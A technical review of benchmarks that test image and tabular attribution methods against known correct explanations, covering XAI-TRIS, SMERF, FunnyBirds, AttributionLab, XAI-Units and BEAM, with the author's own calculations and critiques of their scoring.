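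The watermark is probably the fairest of these marks. A network can recognise a watermark by its shape, but it may need to compare a brightened patch with the rest of the photograph to tell that someone has brightened it. The rest would then act as a suppressor variable, and a faithful mask would include it. (This objection is not in the paper.)

In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small patch, called a trigger, to some of the training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The network learns to predict that class whenever an image contains the patch. Benchmark builders can do the same and expect masks for images with the trigger to mark it. If removing the patch from an image restores the original answer, the patch was essential in that image.

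Clean images keep their correct labels, so the network also uses ordinary features. In a photograph of a dog with the trigger patch added, the dog is still evidence against the attacker's class, and a mask could correctly give it negative values. The network may respond to only part of the patch, such as one corner. The benchmark's designer can test this by covering the patch piece by piece.

### XAI-TRIS: four tasks with small block patterns

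In XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues control the whole image. Each 64-by-64-pixel image contains one or two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris. They generated 40,000 images for each combination of task and background. The third column of the table is inferred from the design.

| Task | How the classes differ | What an accurate network needs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a T near the top left, or an L near the bottom right | either location |
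| Multiplicative | the same, but the shape scales the background instead of being added to it | either location |
| Moving shapes | a T or an L at a random place and rotation | enough of the shape to tell T from L |
| XOR | both shapes in every image, with equal or opposite signs | both shapes |

In the first, third and fourth tasks, an image is a weighted sum of shape and background, x = α × shape + (1 − α) × background. Clark and colleagues adjusted α until networks averaged at least 80% accuracy. The background was random noise, smoothed noise or a grey photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel beside a shape can act as a suppressor variable by helping a network estimate the background underneath the shape.

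Each image in the XOR ("exclusive or") task contains two shapes, each either brighter (+1) or darker (−1) than the background, and the correct label depends on whether the two match. All four combinations are equally common, so a network that uses only one shape can do no better than chance. The networks Clark and colleagues trained on this task reached at least 99.9% accuracy, so they must have used both shapes.

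If t and l are the signs of the two shapes, the product t × l gives the class. Consider a network that computes exactly this product, for an image where both signs are +1. Setting either shape to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each a score of 1. Input times gradient also gives each a score of 1, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives each 1/2. All three methods mark the two shapes equally, so the XOR rule itself is not an obstacle for them. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

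Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on a linear classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. For comparison, they added four masks that contain no information about the model: random numbers, the image itself, and the outputs of the Sobel and Laplace edge detectors. They scored the masks by earth mover's distance and relevance mass, among other measures.

No method was best overall, and many were often not clearly better than the random maps and edge detectors. With smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly every attribution method on both the moving shapes and the XOR task. Most methods also scored lower on smoothed backgrounds than on plain noise, a drop Clark and colleagues attribute to suppressors.

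The edge detector succeeds because the smoothing blurs the background much more than the shapes, so almost all the sharp edges belong to the shapes. It finds these edges whatever the network does. A high score on these images is therefore weak evidence that a method describes the network, but a score below the edge detector's is still a bad sign. The moving shapes are especially easy to see because the networks needed a high α to learn the task, and Clark and colleagues advise caution about those results.

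PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two methods designed partly to deal with suppressors, did best on the XOR task but worse when the shapes moved. Clark and colleagues explain that these methods tend to learn the complete pattern of both classes. In the three tasks with fixed positions, the correct mask is the same for every image, so a method could get a perfect score by returning one fixed picture. Only the moving shapes test whether the mask follows the image. (This last point is an inference.)

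Mask quality also depended on the type of model. Masks for the convolutional network were better when the shapes moved, and masks for the fully connected network were relatively better on the multiplicative and XOR tasks. Explanation methods can therefore produce very different masks for two models that both classify well, either because the models use different pixels or because the methods work better on one of them.

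Explanation methods score similarly low on other drawn images. Tjoa and Guan tested their artificial cells on three networks with average accuracies between 95% and 99%. Most methods missed much of the correct mask, often marking edges and leaving the inside of the cell blank. The scoring is strict, though, because a pixel counts as correct only if the mask places it in the right band of importance.

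### SMERF: networks that follow a stated rule

In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) asked whether methods that work when one object decides the output still work when several do. Their framework, SMERF, uses black 64 by 64 pixel images with up to three white objects at random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box (10 by 10 pixels) and a small box (4 by 4). Kim and colleagues call each of the 12 possible combinations of objects a bucket.

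They label the buckets according to a rule, train a network on them and test it on new images from every bucket. Some pairs of buckets differ in only one object, so comparing them shows whether that object changes the network's answer. The seven rules include these four:

| Rule for class 1 | Correct mask |
|---|---|
| The large box is present | the large box |
| The letter is B, not A | the letter |
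| Both boxes are present | both boxes |
| If the small box is present, the large box must be too; if not, the letter must be B | both boxes, the small box alone or the letter, depending on the image |

The first two rules are "simple" because a single object decides the answer. The other two are "complex". Kim and colleagues also tested three more rules like the last one.

Their main score is relevance mass, and they count anything above one half as a success, which they consider lenient. Under the simple rules, all ten methods passed on average except the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and the related deconvolution method. One version of DeepLIFT was the only method to pass in every bucket that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects.

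Even with a simple rule, the scores fell as the image contained more objects. For a network that detected only the large box, adding a letter shifted some of the explanation's weight away from the box, although the letter did not affect the label.

Every method got worse under the complex rules. Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT barely reached one half on average, while Grad-CAM and DeepShap fell further. No method passed in every bucket of any complex rule, except a version of relevance propagation on the rule that needs both boxes. In some cases, the irrelevant objects received about as much weight as the relevant ones.

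Results also differed widely between buckets, which the averages don't show. Under one of the complex rules, most methods passed on images with only the small box, but all of them failed on images with only the large box or with both. Masks from Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, marked essentially every object under every rule, so a user who didn't know the rule could not have worked it out from them.

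Kim and colleagues found the same decline with two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, and with networks trained to resist small, deliberate changes to their inputs. When they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the worst buckets scored far below one half even for the simple rules. They suggest that SMERF gives a rough upper limit on how well a method will do on real images.

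The scores may still be too generous, because relevance mass doesn't register omissions. When both boxes matter, a mask of only the large one would get a perfect score. Kim and colleagues also use intersection over union, but the large box covers 100 of the 116 correct pixels, so this mask would still score at least 0.76, well above their threshold of 0.5. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

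A mask also can't show some of the reasons for an answer. Under the last rule in the table, the correct mask for an image with a letter and no small box marks only the letter, even though the letter counts only because the box is absent. In XAI-TRIS, a mask can mark where a missing shape would have been, but here the box could have been anywhere.

### Shapes on plain and textured backgrounds

The images so far have yes/no masks or rules that treat the relevant objects alike. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, wanted the correct mask to state how much each object matters. Their AIXI-Shape images contain up to two circles, two squares and two crosses, and a weighted count of the shapes gives the label:

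$$F(I)=0.55\,g_1+0.27\,g_2+0.18\,g_3$$

Here g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the scaled counts of the three shapes. They argue that a network that predicts F accurately must have learned the weights, so the weights can serve as the values in the mask. A second dataset, AIXI-Color, uses circles of three intensities instead of three shapes.

They also define a classification task, with class 1 whenever g₁ − 0.5g₂ is at least zero. They describe this as more objects of the first kind than of the second, but with at most two of each shape in AIXI-Shape, the result is negative only if the first shape is absent and the second is present. In any image that contains the first shape, removing the second has no effect on the class, although the second still has a weight of 0.5. The mask is therefore better suited to the regression tasks. (This is an inference from the formula.)

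To check their masks, the researchers compared them with masks from LIME, which they modified to test up to 64 combinations of hidden objects instead of a random sample. For trained networks, the earth mover's distance between the two sets of masks was 0.07 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 is the worst. The check is somewhat circular, since it uses an attribution method to confirm masks that will later be used to grade attribution methods. It is also easy to pass if LIME hides only whole objects, because its masks can then include little else.

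The same three researchers compared thirteen methods in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* (2023). They placed the shapes on three kinds of background: black and white stripes, a single wood texture, and 5,640 different textures. A convolutional network made nearly perfect predictions on each. The table gives the average earth mover's distance (0 is perfect) and histogram similarity (1 is perfect) for nine of the methods.

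| Method | Distance, stripes | Distance, wood | Distance, many textures | Similarity, stripes | Similarity, wood | Similarity, many textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.245 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.053 | 0.032 | 0.022 | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.202 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.144 |
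| Plain gradient | 0.074 | 0.056 | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.047 | 0.119 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.270 | 0.322 | 0.249 | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.225 | 0.313 | 0.256 | 0.084 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| SHAP | 0.442 | 0.310 | 0.281 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.041 |
| LIME | 0.460 | 0.387 | 0.394 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| RISE | 0.913 | 0.823 | 0.302 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.039 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that methods based on backpropagation, except SmoothGrad, are more faithful than those that hide parts of the image. They attribute the failures to off-distribution inputs, which result both from hiding patches and from the noise SmoothGrad adds. The results for RISE fit this explanation. RISE did much better with many textures, perhaps because the network had learned to ignore the background, so altered patches disturbed it less.

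The distances probably exaggerate the gap. Even a mask spread evenly over the image could hardly be 0.913 away from the shapes if the only problem were misplaced weight. But the printed formula also adds a penalty when two masks have different totals. A method that gives high values everywhere, as RISE often does, would incur a large penalty, while a mostly dark mask would do well. (This is an inference from the formula.)

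Histogram similarity supports the conclusion for wood and for many textures, but with stripes Grad-CAM ranked second of thirteen methods. The highest similarity in the comparison was 0.245, so even the best-scoring method had about three quarters of its weight in the wrong place or proportions.

The ranking also conflicts with results from other benchmarks. Occlusion was the best method on chess checkmates, where removing a piece usually leaves a plausible position. LIME, which the researchers had trusted to check their first datasets, ranks near the bottom here, probably because the standard version hides arbitrary patches of a textured image rather than whole objects on a plain background.

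Guided backpropagation is among the best methods here and among the worst in SMERF. One possible reason is that SMERF's images contain irrelevant objects. If every shape in the textured images counts towards the label, as in the earlier regression tasks, a method can do well by finding shapes without finding out which ones the network uses. As with the Connect Four tournament, masks from a network with random weights would help to settle this. (The explanation is a guess.)

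### Small shapes on crowded backgrounds

Class-activation maps are coarse. For a standard 224 by 224 pixel image, the last convolutional layer may have a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. A map from that layer can't outline an object 15 pixels wide.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset that shows this weakness. Its images contain filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes vary in colour, size, angle and position, and some are very small. All six classes use the same set of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds did not appear in training. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy.

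The researchers used the dataset mainly to grade metrics that need no correct mask. They made masks with five class-activation methods and five others, measured how similar each was to the correct mask, and checked how closely each metric agreed with that similarity. Average Drop, a common metric, agreed least. It measures how much confidence the network loses when given only the highlighted parts of an image, so a mask that highlights the whole image gets a perfect score.

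Their own metric, ARCC, agreed best. It combines a deletion test with two other measures, one of which rewards masks for being small. This may be an advantage on a dataset with many small shapes, and on FunnyBirds ARCC did no better than the deletion test alone. (The explanation is an inference.)

Domeniconi and colleagues also propose RefineCAM as a remedy for coarse maps. It multiplies the maps from several layers so that only pixels marked at every layer remain. They tested it with ARCC on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, the ARCC score rose from 0.37 to 0.51 on one network but fell from 0.15 to 0.07 on another. They don't report how RefineCAM's masks compare with the known shapes, which would have been a more direct test.

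They argue that the background can't predict the class, so marking it is always an error. But a network can tell an empty circle from a filled one only by looking inside, where the background shows through. Likewise, an edge is a contrast between two sides, and one of them is background. A faithful mask could therefore extend slightly beyond the shape. (These objections are not in the paper.)

### Does the network use only the marked region?

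In all of these benchmarks, the region that determines the label may not be the only part of the image the network uses. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues combined dogs and birds with backgrounds that matched the label perfectly. Their network was accurate on the backgrounds alone, so they concluded that a correct mask should mark only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it could be accurate with the animal alone, the background alone or both together, so a mask that marks only the background could be wrong for that network.

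The main evidence for the textured images and the *Waldo* shapes is high accuracy, which doesn't answer the objection. A network has one less reason to use the backgrounds when every class has the same ones, but it can still respond to them in ways that rarely change its answer.

A designer has to show that the network uses the marked region and that it doesn't use the rest. For photographs, Zhou and colleagues' coin-flip labels best meet the first requirement, because no network could be accurate without using the mark. The XOR task meets it for two regions at once. Neither method rules out some influence from other pixels.

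DiFull best meets the second requirement. It needs no evidence about what the network learned, because the other photographs have no connection to the score. But it can't show which pixels matter within the connected photograph, and it tests a network rearranged for the purpose.

SMERF comes closest to meeting both requirements with an ordinary trained network, since its buckets show how the predicted class changes when each object appears or disappears. However, most attribution methods explain a score, not the predicted class. If adding a letter lowers the score for class 1 from 9 to 6 and the network still chooses class 1, the letter is classified as irrelevant even though it changed the score that the mask explains. Also recording the scores for each bucket would reveal this.

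## Making sure the model uses the intended feature

A designer who controls every pixel of an image still doesn't control what a network learns from it. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a network trained on just two images. One has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left. The other has a circle in the centre and another near the lower right. A designer would naturally include both shapes in each image's correct mask. The network classified both images correctly, even when shown only the shapes near the edge. When shown only the central shapes, it got one of the two right, which is no better than guessing. Training on two images is an extreme case, but the network ignored one of the two shapes in each mask.

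To avoid this problem, researchers can either change a trained network's input and measure which features it uses, or set the network's weights by hand so that they know this in advance.

### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measure what a trained network uses. They gave every bird the same plain body and designed 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. These parts make 2,592 possible birds, and they picked 50 of these at random as species. They render the birds from varying viewpoints, with random lighting and background objects.

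Because each picture comes from a 3D scene, the program can redraw the same bird without its beak, showing whatever the beak had hidden. A part's importance is its occlusion score, which is how much the network's score for the species falls when the program removes that part.

A beakless bird would be off-distribution for a network trained only on complete birds. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed between zero and five random parts from half of the 50,000 training images. An incomplete bird can fit several species, so they counted as correct every species that matched the remaining parts.

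They also checked whether the models relied on the background, which many image benchmarks do not do. Images without any bird parts could not be classified better than chance. For the three standard networks they tested, removing a background object lowered the score by less than 5% in at least 99% of cases.

The most direct test of a mask adds up its weight within each of the five parts, then compares the parts' ranking by weight with their ranking by removal score. Hesse and colleagues report the result on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship. The table shows it converted back to an average rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. This conversion is not in the paper. VGG16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them all to each other.

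| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Input times gradient | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

These correlations are low, but most methods did much better at finding a set of parts that matter. When Hesse and colleagues kept only the parts that Integrated Gradients marked as important, the networks gave the same answer for 86% to 94% of the birds. The figures were 88% to 96% for LIME and 59% to 71% for input times gradient. They conclude either that existing methods tend to find the important areas but can't reliably show how much each one matters, or that a mask is too simple a description of the network.

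Another test checks whether the mask changes with the species being explained. It uses two wrong species that each share two parts with the bird, and the two pairs have no part in common. Each species' mask should give more weight to that species' pair than the other mask does. Hesse and colleagues used only images in which removing the parts affected the network's scores as expected. Integrated Gradients passed 91% to 98% of the comparisons. Grad-CAM passed 93% on VGG16 but only 48% on the transformer, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

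The best overall result came from BagNet, a network that classifies small patches separately and combines the results. Hesse and colleagues suggest that a mask suits such a network better because the network processes pixels more independently. LIME's overall score of about 0.3 out of 1 is misleadingly low because Hesse and colleagues treated its masks as yes/no and entered a zero for the two components that need graded scores. On the remaining component, LIME scored between 0.86 and 0.91.

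### When four parts are enough

Removing one part at a time misses redundant parts, and these birds have many. Only 50 of the 2,592 possible birds are species, so a bird with one part missing usually still matches only one species. For about two thirds of the species, any four of the five parts should be enough to identify the bird (this calculation is not in the paper). For those species, a perfect classifier would be just as confident whichever single part was missing, so none of the parts would seem to matter if judged by its probabilities.

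Hesse and colleagues measure the raw class score, which can drop even when the probability doesn't. But the size of the drop depends on how the network adds up surplus evidence. If the five drops are similar, their order is partly noise, and even a good mask will have a low rank correlation. Some of the weak results in the table may therefore be due to the reference scores.

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their score assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, which the real network may not do. They reply that most explanation methods also give each feature its own score, so it makes little sense yet to test explanations on more than individual parts. This is a fair description of masks, but Shapley values also give each feature one score while accounting for combinations of features.

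The dataset could support a better reference. A bird's five parts can be present or missing in only 32 combinations, and the training images include birds with any number of parts missing. Rendering all 32 versions of each of the 500 test birds would take 16,000 images and give exact Shapley values and every sufficient set of parts.

Rendered birds are also simpler than photographs. Hesse and colleagues tried real backgrounds and textured parts, but the networks learned to ignore these and the results hardly changed. They argue that the dataset is useful as long as explanation methods struggle even with simple images, and recommend running it alongside benchmarks that use natural images.

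### From birds to silhouettes

In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to other kinds of data with their synthetic ground-truth framework. For images, they turned the birds into white silhouettes on black. Species that differed only in colour became identical, which left 47 distinct ones. They trained only the last layers of a pre-trained ResNet-50. The network reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.89. They point out that an imperfect network doesn't invalidate the test, because the correct mask comes from the network's own behaviour.

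The table shows two of their measures. They call histogram similarity "SIM". KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model.

| Method | Histogram similarity | ROC area |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 |
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 |

LIME ranks last by similarity but first by ROC area. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the image into segments, which separates the bird from the background. A mask that copied the silhouette would also have a high ROC area, so LIME's 0.93 shows only that it found the bird. Its low similarity suggests that it did not divide the credit correctly among the parts.

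They attribute the other methods' poor ROC areas to a measure that penalises masks for favouring the centre of the image. This is a doubtful explanation for Integrated Gradients. Black background pixels have the same value as the baseline, so their scores should be exactly zero, and everything the method marks should lie on the bird. A value near 0.5 could instead mean that negative scores on the bird ranked below the background's zeros, or that the cut-offs were too coarse to register small scores. (This is an inference, and it assumes that black pixels still have the value zero when they enter the network.)

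The similarity averages also need caution. The three gradient-based methods have an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.43. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is 0.49, so many images must have scored close to 0 or close to 1. A speckled gradient mask seems unlikely to match evenly shaded body parts almost perfectly, so some of the high scores may come from special cases such as blank masks.

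There is a further problem with how they remove parts. An eye in front of the head is invisible in a silhouette because both are white. The paper describes setting a removed part's pixels to black, which would cut an eye-shaped hole into the head and show the network something that the complete silhouette had hidden. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also count the body as a sixth part, whereas Hesse and colleagues never removed it, so that no part would be left floating. (The objections in this and the previous paragraph are not in the paper.)

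### A test the gradient could hardly fail

For tabular data, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used three input features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label depends on whether a weighted sum is above 0.6:

$$a(x)=0.5\sin\tfrac{\pi x_1}{2}+0.25\sin\tfrac{\pi x_2}{2}+0.125\sin\tfrac{\pi x_3}{2}$$

The test used a small network trained on about 4 million examples. A feature's reference importance was the drop in the network's output when that feature was lowered by one step. The plain gradient had a similarity of 0.98 with this reference. The similarity was 0.78 for LORE (a method based on simple local rules), 0.64 for both Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, 0.60 for KernelSHAP and 0.56 for LIME.

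The gradient's near-perfect score follows from the definition. For a small step h, here 0.01, and a unit change eⱼ in feature j,

$$g_j=f(x)-f(x-h\,e_j)\approx h\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

The reference is thus almost the gradient multiplied by a constant, and rescaling both masks to add up to 1 removes the constant. The only remaining differences come from measuring the change over a very short step instead of the slope itself.

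Take the input (1, 0.5, 0.5) and use the weighted sum itself in place of the network. The table shows each feature's share of the total. (The derivation and the example are not in the paper.)

| Definition or method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step down (the benchmark's reference) | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Plain gradient | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Reset to zero | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

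At x₁ = 1 the sine curve is flat, so a small decrease in x₁ barely changes the sum, even though x₁ contributes more to it than the other two features combined. The gradient has a similarity of 0.99 to the benchmark's reference, while Integrated Gradients has 0.36. If the reference instead measured the effect of resetting each feature to zero, Integrated Gradients would score 1 and the gradient 0.35.

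Miró-Nicolau and colleagues have good reasons for using a single step. It needs no baseline, and the changed input is always valid. But it measures the effect of a slight decrease, while most of the other methods in the comparison measure something else.

Benchmarks tend to favour methods that share their definition of importance. Occlusion did best on chess checkmates, where the correct mask came from removing pieces. Liu and colleagues can score methods by their distance from exact Shapley values, which suits methods that estimate them. Such a test is useful for checking how well a practical method approximates the quantity it aims for, but it can't show that this quantity is the right one.

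A method can also score poorly even when it shares the reference's definition. On the silhouettes, LIME and KernelSHAP hid segments by setting them to zero, much as the reference removed parts, but neither did well on similarity, probably because their segments didn't match the parts. It would be safer to score the same masks against several definitions. If a method does badly on all of them, the choice of definition can't explain the failure.

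### A network built to count colours

Zhang and colleagues hand-set the weights of a network whose task is to decide which of several colours covers the most pixels. Every image has four patches in different colours on a dark grey background.

The network first has to recognise a colour, which comes down to recognising whole numbers. For a whole number x, the unit

$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

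gives 1 if x is greater than i, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting two such units gives a detector for exactly one number:

$$I_N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

To detect an orange with red, green and blue values of 255, 127 and 0, the network adds the outputs of the detectors for these three values and subtracts 2. An orange pixel gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. If one value is wrong, the result is 0. Convolutional layers then count the detected pixels of each colour, and a final step turns the counts into probabilities.

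The correct mask gives +1 to pixels of the winning colour, −1 to pixels of the other patch colours and 0 to the background. Zhang and colleagues used precision and recall to compare masks with the correct one, and required an F1 score of at least 0.5 to pass.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | passes if signs are ignored, fails for positive and negative pixels separately |
| LIME | passes with two ways of dividing the image into segments, fails with a third |
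| Integrated Gradients, occlusion | fail with a black baseline, pass with the true background colour |
| Grad-CAM, IBA, ExPerturb | pass for positive pixels, against a blurred version of the mask |

IBA restricts the information that flows through a layer, and ExPerturb uses optimisation to search for a mask. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning existing methods may be more worthwhile than inventing new ones.

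The baseline result is partly built in. With the true background colour as the baseline, Integrated Gradients can't mark the background, just as it can't mark an empty square in chess. DeepSHAP had no such help, because Zhang and colleagues ran it only with the black baseline, to which this network can respond unpredictably. Its wrong signs may therefore have the same cause as the other two methods' failures. (These points are inferences from the set-up.)

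The equal values in the correct mask are also a simplification. Every pixel changes its colour's count by one, but the probabilities respond very differently. Suppose the three largest counts are 500, 499 and 100. One more pixel of the second colour produces a tie, while one more of the third changes almost nothing. A mask that explains the probability should reflect this difference. (The example is not in the paper.)

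Because Zhang and colleagues set their network's weights by hand, they could run an experiment that would be impossible with a trained network. They added channels that are inactive on normal images but send random signals through the network when an unfamiliar colour appears. These channels imitate a trained network's erratic response to off-distribution inputs and can be switched on and off. The researchers then ranked eight attribution methods, once using the known mask and once using the insertion test. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.42 without the erratic response and 0.02 with it. When they used the deletion test instead, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. Eight methods are too few for precise estimates, but the drops support the suspicion that such tests partly measure how a network responds to unusual images.

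### One unit test from input to verdict

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time, to attribution methods. It pairs each of its tabular datasets with a small hand-built network that shows a single behaviour, such as one feature cancelling another.

Their example of cancellation is a system that predicts a patient's risk of death. A normal temperature usually lowers the predicted risk, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. A simple version with the same behaviour (not the package's own network) is

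$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10c)$$

Here x is the measurement, and c is 1 if something cancels it. With x = 2 and c = 1, the output is 0, but it would be 2 if c were 0.

The package computes the correct scores by resetting the features to zero in a fixed order. It resets c first, which raises the output from 0 to 2, so c scores −2. It then also resets x, which lowers the output back to 0, so x scores 2. A correct explanation should therefore show two strong effects that cancel out.

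At this input the ReLU is switched off, so both gradients are zero and input times gradient gives both features 0. Integrated Gradients does the same, because the ReLU is off along the whole path from (0, 0) to (2, 1). DeepLIFT compares the output with the baseline output, finds 0 in both cases and has nothing to distribute. The Shapley values are 1 for x and −1 for c. The package grades each method by its mean squared error, which is 4 for the three gradient-based methods and 1 for Shapley values. They all miss the correct scores, but Shapley values come closer. (This arithmetic is not in the paper.)

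How the methods are judged depends on the order of the resets. If x were reset first, the output would stay at 0, and resetting c afterwards would not change it. Both correct scores would then be 0, and the gradient-based methods would match them exactly. Shapley values average the two orders, so they can't match the correct scores for either order.

In another test, on interacting features, the package resets the features in the opposite order. Suppose x has a weight of 3 if c = 1 and a weight of 1 otherwise. With x = 2 and c = 1, the output is 6. The package resets x first, so x scores 6 and c scores 0. The Shapley values are 4 for x and 2 for c, and the test counts the difference as an error. A user could reasonably prefer the Shapley values, because without c the output would be only 2.

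Both orders are defensible. Lee and colleagues want the first test to reveal conflicts, and resetting x first would hide them. But differences between methods on these tests partly reflect whether a method happens to follow the order the designers chose.

### Which methods failed which behaviours

The table gives the average errors (0 is perfect) on the hand-built networks. The errors have different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

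| Behaviour | Input times gradient | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | Sampled Shapley values | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 | 0.179 |
| One feature sets another's weight | 0 | 0 | 0.073 | 0.128 | 0.099 |
| A value of zero is meaningful | 11.899 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 0.094 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.355 | 0.064 |
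| OR | 3.287 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.352 | 0.064 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the weak results of KernelSHAP and LIME to the linear models these methods fit, which can't follow a strongly non-linear network. That may be right for LIME. But KernelSHAP aims at the same Shapley values as the sampling method, and with enough samples it would reach them on any network. Its much larger errors are more likely to come from too few samples. (This is an inference.)

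In the row on meaningful zeros, the printed formula for the correct answer contradicts the test's purpose. Lee and colleagues designed the test for cases where a zero is important, such as a heart rate of 0, and they write that a method should ideally give such a feature a non-zero score. But the formula resets the feature to zero. If the feature is already zero, nothing changes, so the correct score is 0. As printed, the test therefore rewards methods for ignoring the feature it was meant to highlight, which explains how Integrated Gradients can get a perfect score with a baseline of zero.

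For AND and OR, the package uses a different definition, which divides the credit equally. If three inputs of an OR are true, each receives a third of the change in the output, although removing any one of them would change nothing. This handles redundancy better than removing inputs one at a time, but two rows of the table therefore use a different scoring standard from the rest.

The package's clearest success was finding a software fault. In one test, some features raise the scores of all classes equally, so they don't affect the probabilities. DeepLIFT should ignore these features, but the version in Captum, a widely used library, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied to the wrong kind of output. Applying the step to the raw class scores, as DeepLIFT's designers recommend, reduced the error to zero. On a trained network,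 such a fault would have been hard to tell from a quirk of the network.

### Transformers with known weights

The colour-counting study does not cover transformers, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation. *BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027) builds both convolutional and vision transformer classifiers whose use of each input is known exactly. It criticises earlier benchmarks for relying on "guessed" correct answers.

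They report four problems with widely used attribution methods:

- The accuracy of the masks differs between pixels that count for a class and pixels that count against it.
- The masks highlight every instance of a concept, even when only some of them contribute to the output.
- They misrepresent non-linear relationships between input and output.
- They don't show that an input belongs to a class because a feature is absent.

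Class-activation methods also showed the second problem when given grids with two photographs of the same class. The fourth problem resembles the unmarked empty squares in chess. Because these faults recur in networks with known weights, they are less likely to have been caused by something unknown that a trained network had learned.

### Do failures carry over to trained networks?

Hand-built networks may not behave like trained ones. In the colour detector, for instance, the response has a sharp peak exactly at the target colour, so the gradient has no proper value there and depends on a convention in the software. A trained network is rarely at such a point. (This follows from the formula but is not in the paper.)

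Zhang and colleagues reply that attribution methods are usually claimed to work on any network of a given type, so one counterexample is enough to refute the claim, while passing their test proves little. They add that a method that fails in such a simple setting can't be relied on in a harder one.

The counterexample is logically sound, but the practical conclusion doesn't always follow. Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on their datasets. On the cancellation test, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network but only 0.060 on the trained ones. They suggest that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients vanish.

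A method that succeeds on a hand-built network doesn't always succeed on trained ones either. On the interaction test, Integrated Gradients had no error on the hand-built network but an error of 0.084 on the trained ones, about the same as sampled Shapley values (0.074). Its perfect score probably depended on how the designers built the switch between the two weights. If the weight changed smoothly with c, Integrated Gradients would give 4 and 2 in the example above, the same as Shapley values (this calculation is not in the paper).

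Lee and colleagues accept that results on hand-built networks may not represent real-world performance. They defend hand-building as the only way to guarantee that a model behaves as intended, and offer the trained networks as a comparison. However, they appear to score explanations of the trained networks against the answers for the hand-built ones, so a faithful method will look wrong if a trained network has learned something slightly different. The datasets have at most 20 features, so researchers could reset the features in each trained network, as Hesse and colleagues do with the parts of a bird, and take the correct scores from the network itself.

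## Why essential features receive low importance

A feature can be essential and still get a low score from an attribution method that works exactly as its designers intended. Consider a model with a strong feature q and a weaker feature p, each either present (1) or absent (0):

$$f(q,p)=\sigma\big(10\,(3q+p-3.5)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. With both features present, the output is 0.993. Without p, the sum 3q + p is only 3, which falls short of the threshold of 3.5, and the output drops to 0.007. Without q, it drops almost exactly to 0. Both features are therefore essential, and to nearly the same degree. (This example and the other small models below do not come from the papers.)

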